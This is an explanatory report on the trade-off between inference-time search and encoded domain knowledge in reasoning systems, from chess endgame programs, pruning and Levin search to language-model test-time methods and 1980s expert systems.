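# Inference-time search and encoded domain knowledge in AI reasoning systems

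## What are search and encoded knowledge in a reasoning system?

A reasoning system is a computer program that answers questions or chooses actions by working through a problem in steps. Examples include theorem provers, chess programs, rule-based systems for medical diagnosis and the large language models of 2026. Broadly, such a program can reach an answer by search, which means generating candidates after it receives the question, then comparing and revising them. It can also apply encoded knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject that people put into it beforehand. Most working systems combine the two, and researchers have argued about the right mixture since the first chess programs of the 1950s.

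The first route is usually called inference-time search, where "inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training one. Test-time compute is a broader term for all the computation a system uses on one question. Encoded knowledge is domain knowledge that people wrote into a system explicitly, such as rules, tables, instructions, or a model of a factory for a scheduling program. A reader could in principle find this knowledge in the system and check it.

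A simple chess ending shows how search and encoded knowledge differ. White has a king and a rook, Black has only a king, and White must force checkmate, an attack on the Black king that Black has no legal way to escape. Club players can do this without much thought. Engineers and programmers have been mechanising it for more than a century, by looking up the move in a complete table, following a written rule, or searching.

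### Why search gets expensive

A search problem consists of states, moves that lead from one state to another, and a goal test. In the ending, a state is the position of the three pieces and whose turn it is. The moves are the legal chess moves, and the goal test is whether White has given checkmate.

The amount of computation a search needs depends on the branching factor, *b*, which is the number of moves available in a typical state, and the depth, *d*, which is the number of moves between the start and the goal. One move leads to *b* states, and each of those leads to *b* more, so there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> different paths after *d* moves. With ten moves available in each state, there are a thousand paths after three moves and a million after six.

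Even king and rook against king produces a very large search tree. If White has roughly sixteen moves per turn and Black roughly four, the average branching factor is eight (the geometric mean). The longest wins with Black to move end on White's sixteenth move, according to *Chess Endgame Database for White King and Rook against Black King (KRK)* (Bain and van Hoff, 1994). Those wins last 32 single moves, which gives 8<sup>32</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup>, paths. White needs only one good move in each position, but the plan has to work against every reply. Even a program that always guessed White's best move would therefore have to check 4<sup>16</sup> lines of play, about four billion, to prove the win.

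But the whole ending has only 28,056 positions with Black to move, excluding mirror images. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so a program that remembers the positions it has settled needs to work out each one only once. Bain and van Hoff built their table in a single repeated process of this kind, because working out each entry separately would have taken far too much computation. This method depends on the board being nearly empty. For chess as a whole, van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of 10<sup>50</sup> legal positions in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

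The size of a search also depends on how the problem is described. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, recalled a puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed. Searching through ways of laying dominoes looks hopeless, but describing the board by colour shows that no covering exists. Each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Newell noted that nobody had yet found a reasonable way to give a program the task of finding the better description. A search program usually gets its problem description from its author, so some encoded knowledge is present before the search starts.

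### Three programs for one ending

The table-driven program needs nearly all its knowledge stored in advance. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994), the table is 519 kilobytes. Each row gives the squares of the three pieces, with Black to move, and either the number of moves White needs to mate or "draw". There are 2,796 draws, mostly positions where Black can take the rook.

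The table's rows don't list moves, so the program tries each of White's legal moves, looks up the resulting position and plays the move that leads to the smallest number. The table evidently keeps only one copy of positions that mirror each other, since OpenML, a public library of datasets, lists four files and four ranks for the White king but eight of each for the Black king. The program may therefore have to flip the board before looking up a position.

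If the entries are right, the program plays perfectly. A wrong entry produces a wrong move with no warning. Bain and van Hoff say they cannot guarantee that their entries are right, although the totals match those of an earlier table. If there is even one pawn on the board, the program has no entry to look up.

The written rule is much older. The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine with the rule wired into its circuits, and McShane (2022), in *El Ajedrecista*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

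1. If the Black king enters the same side of the board as the rook (the three files at either edge), move the rook to the opposite side.
2. Otherwise, if the rook is more than one rank from the Black king, bring it one rank closer.
3. Otherwise, if the kings are more than two ranks apart, bring the White king one rank closer.
4. If they are exactly two ranks apart, count the files between them. On an odd number, make a waiting move with the rook. On an even number, step the White king one file towards its opponent. On zero, advance the rook a rank and give check.

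Each move takes a few comparisons and no looking ahead. The play is correct but slow. McShane followed the recipe from a favourable position and mated on move 20. A computer found mate in 11 from the same position.

*Representation of Knowledge for Chess Endgames* (Bramer, 1977) explains that the worst case is more serious, because the machine could take as many as 62 moves and the laws of chess let the defender claim a draw after 50. The machine also worked only from certain starting positions, with the rook off the two centre files and on a rank between the kings. Within those limits it seems always to have found a move and eventually reached mate, so a user who knew the limits would know when to trust it.

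A searching program needs the least knowledge in advance: the rules of movement, the test for checkmate, and a way to recognise disasters such as stalemate or a lost rook. Bramer points out that a program with only this knowledge would play perfectly but would need a prohibitive amount of search. That judgement applied to the computers of 1977 and to search that does not store its results. In larger problems, the program still runs out of time before it reaches the end of the game, so it must somehow judge unfinished positions.

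The program uses a heuristic, a rule or function that estimates which options are promising, so that it can skip the others. Zuidema (1974), in *Chess, How to Program the Exceptions?*, shows how much then depends on the estimate. Zuidema, an international chess master, wrote a program that looked one move ahead and chose the move that left the Black king the least room, measured as the number of squares in the quadrant that the rook fenced off. A three-by-four quadrant gives a room of twelve, minus any squares the White king controls.

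The program always won within fifty moves, but Zuidema easily found a position where it needed 27. In another position it rejected a good rook move without examining it, because one of its shortcuts classed rook moves to that file as pointless. He then wrote a better version. The program grew from 275 lines to 390, and the part that measured room tripled from 45 lines to 135. He called the improvement small, and the new rules also had exceptions.

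### How language models search

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It draws candidate moves from its training and has no built-in list of legal ones, so some may be illegal or absurd. Researchers have developed four forms of search for such models.

The simplest form of search is one long chain of reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and may try a line, notice a mistake and go back. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) puts OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 in this group. Many such models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Asked about the rook ending, a model might propose a check, see that it lets the Black king into the larger half of the board, and look for a quieter move. This is search only in a loose sense, since no separate program records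 which lines the model has tried. *AgentTTS* (2025) cites the argument that a long chain can also spoil intermediate results that were correct.

Another method is to sample many answers independently and select one. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of twenty is right is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. A right answer is useful only if the system can identify it. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the common ways to select an answer: ask a model to choose among the samples, have a separate model score them, or take a weighted vote. A vote fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Generating answers and selecting one are separate tasks, and *CIPHER* (2026) criticises earlier work on agents for conflating them.

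Tree search comes closest to the chess programs. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring model rates each unfinished line, and the program extends only the best few. *AgentTTS* describes versions guided by a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps, whereas other reward models score only finished answers. The scorer serves the same purpose as "room" did for Zuidema, and can mislead in the same way. More structure does not always improve results. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) compared several ways of sampling in parallel, including beam search (which keeps a fixed number of partial lines) and tree search, and got the best results from the simplest method, which draws several candidates and keeps the one with the best score.

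In an agent loop, the model acts on something outside itself, observes the result and decides what to do next. A harness is the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, studied such loops on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on coloured grids. Nobody tells the agent what the objects are, what the controls do or what completes a level, so it must find out by acting. A solution scores lower if it uses more actions than human players needed.

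An agent playing the rook ending would make its move on a real board and wait for Black's reply. It would learn what Black actually does, which calculation alone could not tell it, but it could not take the move back. The same study scored every harness on twenty held-out games, which were not used to build or tune the system. This precaution matters for any claim about such systems.

Surveys classify these methods differently. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) sorts them into parallel, sequential, hybrid and internal methods, and counts tree search as sequential, while *AgentTTS* calls it parallel. Where a method's candidates come from and what selects among them matter more than its label.

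### Where the knowledge sits

Encoded knowledge is one of three kinds that a reasoning system can use, along with learned and retrieved knowledge. Learned knowledge is held in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model trained on chess manuals may well generate the advice that the rook should cut off the enemy king, but nobody can point to a line in the model that contains this rule. Retrieved knowledge stays outside the system until the system looks it up, as when an agent opens an endgame manual during a game. People often call this searching too, but this report always calls it retrieval, because finding a document and working out an answer are different operations that fail in different ways.

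*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes test-time methods as often looking for a correct reasoning path rather than relying on the model's inherent knowledge. This is a fair description of their aim, but the model generates every step of the path using its weights. A language model that succeeds by searching, without hand-written rules, therefore still draws on a great deal of knowledge.

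The distinction between search and encoded knowledge is not perfectly sharp. A computer calculated the rook table, but it counts as encoded knowledge because people installed it in explicit form. One could equally call it the saved result of a search.

Encoded knowledge comes as facts, procedures and checkers. People who argue about whether search can replace it often make the mistake of treating these as one thing.

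A fact is a statement of how things are, such as "White mates in eleven from here." That fact follows from the rules of chess, so a long enough search can recover it. The fifty-move limit is a convention, so a program that lacks it cannot work it out by reasoning about the pieces.

A procedure specifies what to do and in what order. Torres's rule is one example, and a harness that makes a model draft a plan before it edits a file encodes another. A search may rediscover a procedure or find a better one, because the test of a procedure is whether it works.

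A checker accepts or rejects a candidate answer. Examples include proof checkers, software test suites, and models that grade other models' work, though a grading model can be wrong. In chess, a program can check for mate quickly and without error, but verifying that a move is the best one takes the whole search unless a finished table of solved positions is available.

The ending also shows why a correct program may still be hard to supervise. Van Emden and Vellino draw on a distinction from Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence. A person can read a full-search program and see that it is right, but could never carry out its calculations by hand. Looking up a move in a table is easy, but the table doesn't show the reason for the move. Rules lie in between, and Michie wanted programs of this kind so that human experts could follow what a machine was doing and step in.

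Being able to follow a program is related to predictability, which is how well one can say in advance what a system will do, how often it will fail and where. However, one is possible without the other. Torres's machine played poorly, but one could forecast its every move from a short list of rules, while a stronger program that searches under a time limit may change its move if it has another second to search.

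There are two questions to ask about any reasoning system. Can search, given enough computation, replace the knowledge that people would otherwise have to write down? And does search or encoded knowledge make the system's behavior easier to predict, especially where mistakes have serious consequences?

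## How much search does a piece of knowledge save?

A program that can check answers can in principle find a correct one without knowing anything else about the subject, by testing every possible answer until one passes. This can take too long, so one way to value a piece of knowledge is by how much search it saves. The clearest figures for this saving come from game trees.

### Pruning a game tree

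A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that looks six moves ahead, three for each side, reaches 35<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. It scores each one with a heuristic and works backwards, taking the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same result with less work. Suppose White has two moves, Black has three replies to each, and a higher score is better for White.

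1. The program examines all three replies to White's first move and finds scores of 5, 7 and 9. Black would choose the 5, so the first move is worth 5.
2. It turns to White's second move and examines one reply, which scores 3.
3. Black could play that reply, so the second move is worth 3 at most. White already has a move worth 5.
4. The program skips the other two replies. Even if one of them scored 100, Black would not play it.

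The program has looked at four positions instead of six. Deeper in the tree, it keeps track of two numbers, the score White is already sure of (alpha) and the score Black can already hold White to (beta). It stops searching a position once its score can no longer affect the result.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had started with White's worse move, it would have had to examine all six positions. With perfect ordering, it examines only *b*<sup>⌈*d*/2⌉</sup> + *b*<sup>⌊*d*/2⌋</sup> − 1 final positions, where the brackets mean rounding half the depth up and down. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore derived this formula. For *b* = 35 and *d* = 6 it gives 42,875 + 42,875 − 1 = 85,749, about one position in 21,000.

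Each of the two large terms counts the positions needed for one proof. To show that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs one good move at each of White's three turns but must consider all 35 replies at each of Black's, which makes 35<sup>3</sup> positions. Showing that Black can hold White to that score takes another 35<sup>3</sup>, with the roles reversed. The proofs share the line in which both sides play their best moves, so one is subtracted to avoid counting its final position twice. With perfect ordering, looking twelve moves ahead would take about 3.7 billion positions, twice as many as looking six moves ahead without pruning.

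The pruning rule is not specific to chess. The chess knowledge is in the move ordering, where a mistake slows the search but does not change the result. By contrast, the shortcut in Zuidema's program could change the result, and it led the program into error.

Perfect ordering would require knowing the best moves before searching for them, so no real program achieves it. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured how close three tournament programs came: Phoenix for chess, Keyano for Othello and Chinook for checkers. They counted how often, in positions where pruning took place, the first move tried was enough to trigger it. The figure was over 90 to 95 percent in positions searched deeply. Near the bottom of the tree, where most positions are, it was roughly 90 percent for Phoenix and Chinook and 75 percent for Keyano.

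Much of this ordering knowledge came from search itself. The programs searched to a shallow depth, stored the best moves, and tried those moves first in the next, deeper search. At the bottom of the tree, where there were no stored moves, Phoenix and Chinook used a running record of moves that had worked elsewhere in the search, while Keyano used fixed knowledge of Othello. The games differ too much to compare the two methods fairly, but these examples do show that a program can generate useful knowledge while it searches.

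Real game trees are also less regular than the formula assumes. Positions recur, as they do in the rook ending, and Plaat and colleagues found that recognising the repeats made the smallest possible tree four times smaller in chess at depth nine and nine times smaller in checkers at depth fifteen. The number of legal moves varies too. A series of checks leaves the opponent few replies, so refuting a move with checks may take much less work than refuting it with a quiet move. Plaat and colleagues concluded that uniform trees are unsuitable for predicting how well a search method will perform in practice. The figure of 85,749 therefore helps explain why ordering matters, but it is a poor forecast for any particular chess program.

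### Exchanging memory for time

Another way to save search is to use a pattern database, a table of exact solution lengths for a simplified version of a problem. Richard Korf applied the method to Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, far too many to store.

Ignoring the edge pieces of a Rubik's Cube leaves the eight corners, which have 8! × 3<sup>7</sup> = 88,179,840 arrangements. A computer can work backwards from the solved cube and record the fewest turns needed to solve each arrangement of corners. No entry is larger than eleven, so each fits in four bits and the table takes up 44 megabytes.

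Suppose a program is looking for a solution of at most 18 turns. It has made ten turns, and according to the table, the corners need at least nine more. Solving the whole cube can't take fewer turns than solving its corners, so this line needs at least 19 turns and the program abandons it. As with alpha-beta pruning, the shortcut is safe, because the table never overestimates the remaining distance and so can't rule out a solution within the limit.

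By a rough estimate, a table with *m* entries divides the number of arrangements the program must search by about *m*. If each turn leads to *b* new arrangements, the table covers about log<sub>*b*</sub> *m* levels of the simplified problem, and a typical entry is about that large. The program can then stop that many levels early. For the cube, the corner table would reduce the search from 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements to about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup>.

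On this estimate, doubling the table halves the search. It assumes that the tree grows evenly and that the simplified problem is a fair guide to the full one. A table that ignored the pieces causing the difficulty would use as much memory but save much less search. Someone has to choose what to leave out, so the table contains a little human knowledge of the puzzle even though the computer fills it in.

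### Counting knowledge in bits

Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, provides a way to measure move ordering and corner tables on one scale, though they seem to have little in common. It tries possible programs for producing the answer, rather than possible answers, and gives more time to shorter programs.

The search runs in rounds. In round *k*, a program of *ℓ* bits gets 2<sup>*k*−*ℓ*</sup> steps, so each extra bit halves its share. A checker tests each program's output, and if none passes, the next round doubles every program's steps. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total of the shares in round *k* to at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps.

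A program of length *ℓ* that takes *T* steps to solve the problem will finish in the first round where 2<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> × *T*. All the rounds up to that point take at most a few times as long as this. The cost of Levin search is therefore roughly

2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> × *T*,

which is the running time of the solution multiplied by two to the power of its length in bits.

Suppose the shortest program that solves a problem is 30 bits long and runs for 1,000 steps. Levin search needs about 2<sup>30</sup> × 1,000 steps, or about a trillion. Now suppose that someone who knows the field supplies a library of useful routines. The solution can call one of them by a short name instead of spelling it out, which shortens it to 18 bits. The search now needs about 260 million steps. Shortening the program by 12 bits has cut the search by a factor of 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096. At a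 billion steps per second, it takes a quarter of a second instead of 18 minutes.

Levin's search works unchanged on every problem whose answers can be checked. It is slower than the best specialised program by a factor that depends on the length of that program but not on the size of the problem. Even for a program of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters, that factor is about 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or more than 10<sup>300</sup>.

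The saving from move ordering can also be measured in bits. Picking one move from 35 takes log<sub>2</sub> 35, or about 5.1 bits. A perfect ordering does this at three of the six levels in each proof, which comes to 15.4 bits. Alpha-beta needs two proofs, which doubles the search and subtracts one bit, so the net saving is 14.4 bits, the same factor of 21,000 as before.

Knowledge can take far more bits to store than it saves on one problem. The corner table reduces the search for each cube by a factor of about 88 million, or 26 bits. Its entries occupy 353 million bits because the table must include the right entry for any cube the program is given.

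A library also can't shorten every solution. At most 2<sup>18</sup> different programs can have 18-bit descriptions, so a code that gives some programs short descriptions has to give others longer ones. A library designed for the wrong field might lengthen the solution from 30 bits to 42, and the search would take 4,096 times as long as it would with no library.

### Training data as saved time

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) extended Levin's argument to language models, which don't work through lists of programs, by treating a chain of reasoning as a path that the model takes with a certain probability. A path with probability *p* has a description length of −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a chain that the model has a one in 2<sup>30</sup> chance of producing has a description length of 30 bits.

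Proper time measures the work of finding a path as the path's number of steps divided by its probability. The division is necessary because a lucky guess can make a run shorter without making the problem easier. For example, a program that has to find a secret string of 20 bits can go through all 2<sup>20</sup> possibilities, or it can guess the first ten bits at random and go through the 2<sup>10</sup> possible endings. The second run is about a thousand times shorter, but its chance of success is only one in 1,024. Dividing by the probability correctly gives 2<sup>20</sup> in both cases.

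In the main theorem, *h* is a chain of reasoning that solves the problem, *T* is the number of steps in *h*, and *D* is the training data.

1. Before training, the cost of finding *h* is *T* divided by the model's probability of producing *h*. In bits, this is *T* × 2<sup>*ℓ*(*h*)</sup>.
2. After training, the same chain has a new description length, *ℓ*(*h*|*D*), and the cost is *T* × 2<sup>*ℓ*(*h*|*D*)</sup>.
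3. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the speed-up, 2<sup>*ℓ*(*h*) − *ℓ*(*h*|*D*)</sup>. The running time cancels out.
4. The difference in the exponent is the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution, *I*(*h*:*D*). It is the number of bits that the data removes from the description of the solution.

So log<sub>2</sub>(speed-up) = *I*(*h*:*D*). For example, if training raises the chance of the right chain from one in 2<sup>30</sup> to one in 2<sup>18</sup>, the data has supplied twelve bits of information and the search is 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, times faster.

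The paper states this result in two forms. The form derived above is exact and measures information using a particular model's probabilities. The introduction gives a more ambitious form, about the largest speed-up any solver could get from the data. This form replaces the model's probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No general method can calculate that length, and Achille and Soatto use it as a stand-in for the best achievable result in the long run.

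They also say that the exact version follows from simple algebra once proper time has been defined. It converts a change in probability into time saved but doesn't predict how large that change will be, so someone still has to train the model to find out.

The accounting is still useful because it applies to every source of knowledge. Achille and Soatto point out that the same formula covers training data, retrieved documents, and instructions in a prompt. Ten relevant bits, which take only a few words of a prompt, make the search about a thousand times faster. If the prompt gives the complete plan, the model has nothing to search for and only has to carry out the *T* steps. By this measure, encoded and learned knowledge both shorten the search, but they differ in how many relevant bits they supply and how much effort it takes to supply them.

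The theorem's most important assumption is that the system can verify a solution. A perfect checker ensures that the search always ends in a right answer, so only its speed can improve. If the checker is imperfect, a model may reach a wrong answer sooner. Achille and Soatto call their setting "admittedly narrow", since most real problems also require the system to learn what a good answer is.

The search also has to be well organised, because drawing complete chains until one succeeds may take too long. Suppose a model has a small chance of producing a chain of two steps, half that chance of producing one of four steps, a quarter of that chance of producing one of eight, and so on. Each possibility adds the same amount to the average length, so the average is infinite. The system has to abandon long attempts and restart, or keep several going at once. With a suitable schedule of restarts,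 the average search time is within a logarithmic factor of the time needed with the best possible cut-off.

The theorem includes the reasoning steps taken after a question arrives but excludes the resources needed to collect the data, train the model and run the checker. It also assumes that the solution is among the chains of reasoning the model could produce, which may be false when the problem depends on a fact that reasoning can't reveal.

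The theorem can also be used to calculate how much knowledge a system needs to meet a time limit. If an untrained system would need *L* steps but has time for only *T*, it must acquire log<sub>2</sub>(*L*/*T*) bits. A system that would need 2<sup>40</sup> steps but has time for 2<sup>30</sup> must therefore acquire ten bits. If it has time for all 2<sup>40</sup>, it needs none, and Achille and Soatto worry that very large models trained without any penalty for time could end up in this position. Such a model would get perfect scores by brute force and learn nothing it could use elsewhere. They support this with a theoretical argument and a sketched curve, but report no experiment in which it happened.

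### Preparation and deliberation

Allen Newell described the choice between knowledge and search as a design problem long before language models. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) summarises a book in which he argued that psychology should build theories covering the whole range of human thought. In the book, he distinguished preparation, the stored knowledge a system can apply at once, from deliberation, the search it does when faced with a task.

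Newell made these the two axes of a chart, so that every system is a point on it. An expert system with thousands of rules and almost no search is high on preparation. A chess machine with a few rules and an enormous search is far along the deliberation axis. Two families of curves then cross the chart:

- **Curves of equal performance** connect the mixtures that do a task equally well. They slope downwards, because a system with more knowledge needs less search to get the same result.
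- **Curves of equal cost** connect the mixtures that use the same total resources. They slope downwards too, because spending more on knowledge leaves less for search.

A system reaches a given level of performance most efficiently at the point where its performance curve just touches the lowest equal-cost curve. At any other point on the performance curve, the designer could get the same result with fewer resources by shifting some from search to knowledge, or from knowledge to search.

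The pattern database is a simple example. If *m* is the number of table entries and *t* is the number of positions searched, then *m* × *t* = *n* by the rough estimate above. Every point on this curve gives equal performance, since it solves the same cube. If we give one table entry the same weight as examining one position, the total to minimize is *m* + *t*, which is lowest when *m* and *t* are equal, at about 6.6 billion each for Rubik's Cube. The less weight we give memory relative to computation, the larger the best table is. The same table can also be reused for many cubes, while each cube needs its own search, so the best mixture depends on how many problems the system will face.

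Newell's main example in the book was Soar, a program he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar can turn deliberation into preparation as it runs. It uses stored rules to choose the next step in a problem. When the rules are not enough to settle on a step, Soar reaches an "impasse" and has to search for a solution. A process called chunking then saves the solution as new rules. As *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) explains, this keeps Soar from running into the same impasse again.

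Chunking helps only if a similar situation comes up again, and each new rule is one more for the system to consider. Achille and Soatto describe the same difficulty for language models. Giving a model a tool or routine for a common operation, such as a standard mathematical transform, can replace thousands of reasoning steps. But a larger collection of tools also adds work for whatever has to choose among them and check their results.

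### The no-free-lunch theorem

The right knowledge can speed up a search thousands of times, but David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem shows that no search method is better at everything, given a particular meaning of "everything".

Take a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives each candidate a score, and the theorem considers every possible function. A search method, *a*, chooses a candidate, sees its score, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next. It never tries the same candidate twice. Let *d* be the list of scores it has seen after *m* tries. For any two methods *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, and any list *d*,

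Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>).

If we sum over all possible functions, both methods have the same total probability of producing any given list of scores. Any measure of success that depends only on those scores therefore has the same average for both, however sophisticated either method is.

A case with three candidates shows why. Each candidate is either right or wrong, so there are eight possible problems. Whichever candidate a method tries first is right in four of them. The second is right in two of the remaining four, and the third is right in one of the remaining two. In the last problem, no candidate is right. These counts are the same for every method. Changing the order after a failure doesn't help, because the failure gives no information about the remaining candidates.

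On larger problems too, a method that always moves towards better scores does no better, averaged over every possible function, than one that always moves towards worse ones. The no-free-lunch theorem covers only the number of candidates a method tries, not the computation it uses to choose them.

The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible functions. A uniform draw chooses each candidate's score separately at random, so similar candidates are no more likely than any others to have similar scores. Almost all such functions have no pattern. With a million candidates, each right or wrong, the full list of scores takes a million bits to write down, and fewer than one list in 500 can be described in at least ten fewer bits. The rules of chess, by contrast, fit on a few pages and determine the result of every possible game.

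I find this reply convincing, but limited. The theorem rules out a search method that needs no assumptions, and people solving real problems can make assumptions. But the reply doesn't show that any particular heuristic suits a particular problem. The theorem implies that a heuristic with an advantage on some functions has a matching disadvantage on others, much as giving some programs short names means giving the rest longer ones. Its users therefore need a reason to think that it helps with their problems.

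The same limit applies to Levin search, even though it works on every problem with a checker. Levin search guarantees only that its running time will be within a certain factor of that of the best program for the task. When the scores have no pattern, the best program can do little more than try the candidates one by one, so Levin search has no advantage over doing the same.

Achille and Soatto argue that the simplicity of the world is not enough to explain why learning works. If a process with a short description generates all of a system's problems, the system can learn only about that process from past examples. The logarithm of the speed-up then can't exceed the length of the description, however much data the system sees. For learning to keep increasing the speed-up, past and future problems have to share an ever-growing stock of reusable facts and methods, some needed often but most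 needed rarely.

They think human writing is like this, based on an empirical pattern known as Hilberg's law, in which the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text grows in proportion to their length raised to a power *β* between zero and one. From this they derive that the training text a system needs to get nearly the full speed-up on solutions of length *L* is proportional to *L*<sup>1/(1−*β*)</sup>. Their worked example seems to contain a mistake. They use an exponent of 1.25 and conclude that solutions of 10,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) need about 100,000 tokens of training data. With their value of *β* = 0.8, the exponent should be 5, and the formula taken at face value gives 10<sup>20</sup> tokens.

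## What did expert systems and game programs show?

From the 1960s to the 1990s, researchers built programs near both ends of Newell's chart. Expert systems relied mostly on knowledge, while chess programs relied mostly on search. Both approaches worked, and the two groups of researchers drew contradictory general lessons from their successes.

### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

An expert system answers questions in a narrow field by applying rules that its programmers wrote down with the help of specialists. A typical rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". The program keeps its rules in a knowledge base, and a separate part called the inference engine applies them in one of two ways:

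- **Forward chaining** starts from the known facts. The engine applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, worked like this.
- **Backward chaining** starts from a possible conclusion. The engine looks for rules that would establish it, then for evidence that would satisfy their conditions. MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections, worked like this.

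Neither engine is sophisticated. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded that such programs owed their ability to their rules. His first evidence was Dendral, a program he built with Joshua Lederberg, Bruce Buchanan and Carl Djerassi to work out the structure of a molecule from its formula and laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, listed the number of candidate structures Dendral proposed for one compound, C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>43</sub>N, as it gained more chemistry:

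| Knowledge added | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra | 1 |

Going from 43 million candidates to one is a reduction of about 25 bits, and the last row of the table accounts for 20 of them. But the NMR rules are useless without an NMR spectrum of the sample, so much of that reduction depended on a new measurement that chemical theory could not have replaced. Some of the reduction attributed to knowledge in the table therefore came from data.

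Lenat and Feigenbaum generalised from cases like this one to their "knowledge principle", that a program performs a complex task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They counted facts, methods and rules of thumb as knowledge. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, read a draft of the paper and pointed out that people had always accepted the need for domain knowledge. The principle is new only if "primarily" means that general reasoning methods contribute little by comparison.

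Lenat and Feigenbaum did mean this. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that no undiscovered control structure stood in the way. They also described how the value of knowledge changes as a program acquires more of it:

1. Below a certain minimum, the program can't even state the problem.
2. From there up to the competence of an ordinary practitioner, each added piece is worth more than the last. Many practical tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules to reach this level.
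3. Between the practitioner and the top expert, new rules mostly cover rare cases. Knowledge and search are about equally good value here, since otherwise the practitioners would have bothered to learn the rest.
4. Beyond the expert, more knowledge of the same kind adds very little.

This position is more careful than the slogan "knowledge is power", which Lenat and Feigenbaum also used. It predicts that encoded knowledge will help most in narrow fields where practitioners already know what to do and can correct the program when it goes wrong. The thousands of expert systems in use by 1987 were built for fields like these, so they are weak evidence about others. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed several areas where the principle might not apply, including perception, movement, tasks with an adequate algorithm, and tasks that nobody yet understands.

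They also made an exception for chess. In most fields, they argued, a faster computer speeds up an exponentially growing search by only a constant factor, while knowledge can reduce the exponent. But where the target is fixed, as in "beating all humans at chess", a large enough constant factor could suffice. They published this exception ten years before a computer beat the world champion, so that result does not refute them.

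### The breadth hypothesis

Expert systems were known to perform well inside their field but absurdly just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a program for skin diseases that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. In another example, someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. A person would see that the machine can still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. A factory scheduling program would miss this because its author had represented the machine only in the detail that normal scheduling requires.

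Their explanation, which they called the breadth hypothesis, was that people who run out of specialist knowledge can fall back on more general knowledge or on analogies from distant fields. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can apply general electronics, think of leaks in water pipes, or try shaking it. On this view, a program would need an enormous amount of everyday knowledge to cope with surprises.

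Some of the evidence came from Lenat's own search programs. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics for combining and modifying them, and explored from there without a fixed goal. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped producing interesting results. Its successor, Eurisko, could also modify its heuristics. It ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields and also reached a limit. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they had expected processor time to be the limit, but that the programs had stalled because they started with too little knowledge about the world.

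That is some of the best evidence in the paper, though it comes from Lenat, who wrote both programs, and has other possible explanations. Lenat came to think that AM did well in mathematics partly because its programming language, Lisp, suited the subject. Small changes to a mathematical function written in Lisp often produced another meaningful function, while small changes to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. On this account, the description of the problem limited the search, as it did in Newell's domino puzzle.

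McCarthy agreed that programs lacked common sense and had said so before Lenat and Feigenbaum did. His objection was about how to add it. MYCIN, for example, did not encode the fact that bacteria are living things or that events happen in time. McCarthy suspected that adding such knowledge would require rebuilding the program on new foundations, not just adding rules, although the existing medical rules might still be usable.

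McCarthy also asked how a program would combine separate bodies of knowledge. It might contain knowledge about horses and about children's birthday parties but nothing that connects them. If someone proposes bringing a horse to a party, the program has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what the others will do while one child rides, and what happens if some of them are frightened. He thought this would require logic or something equivalent. Even with both bodies of knowledge, the program still has to search for the right combination of facts.

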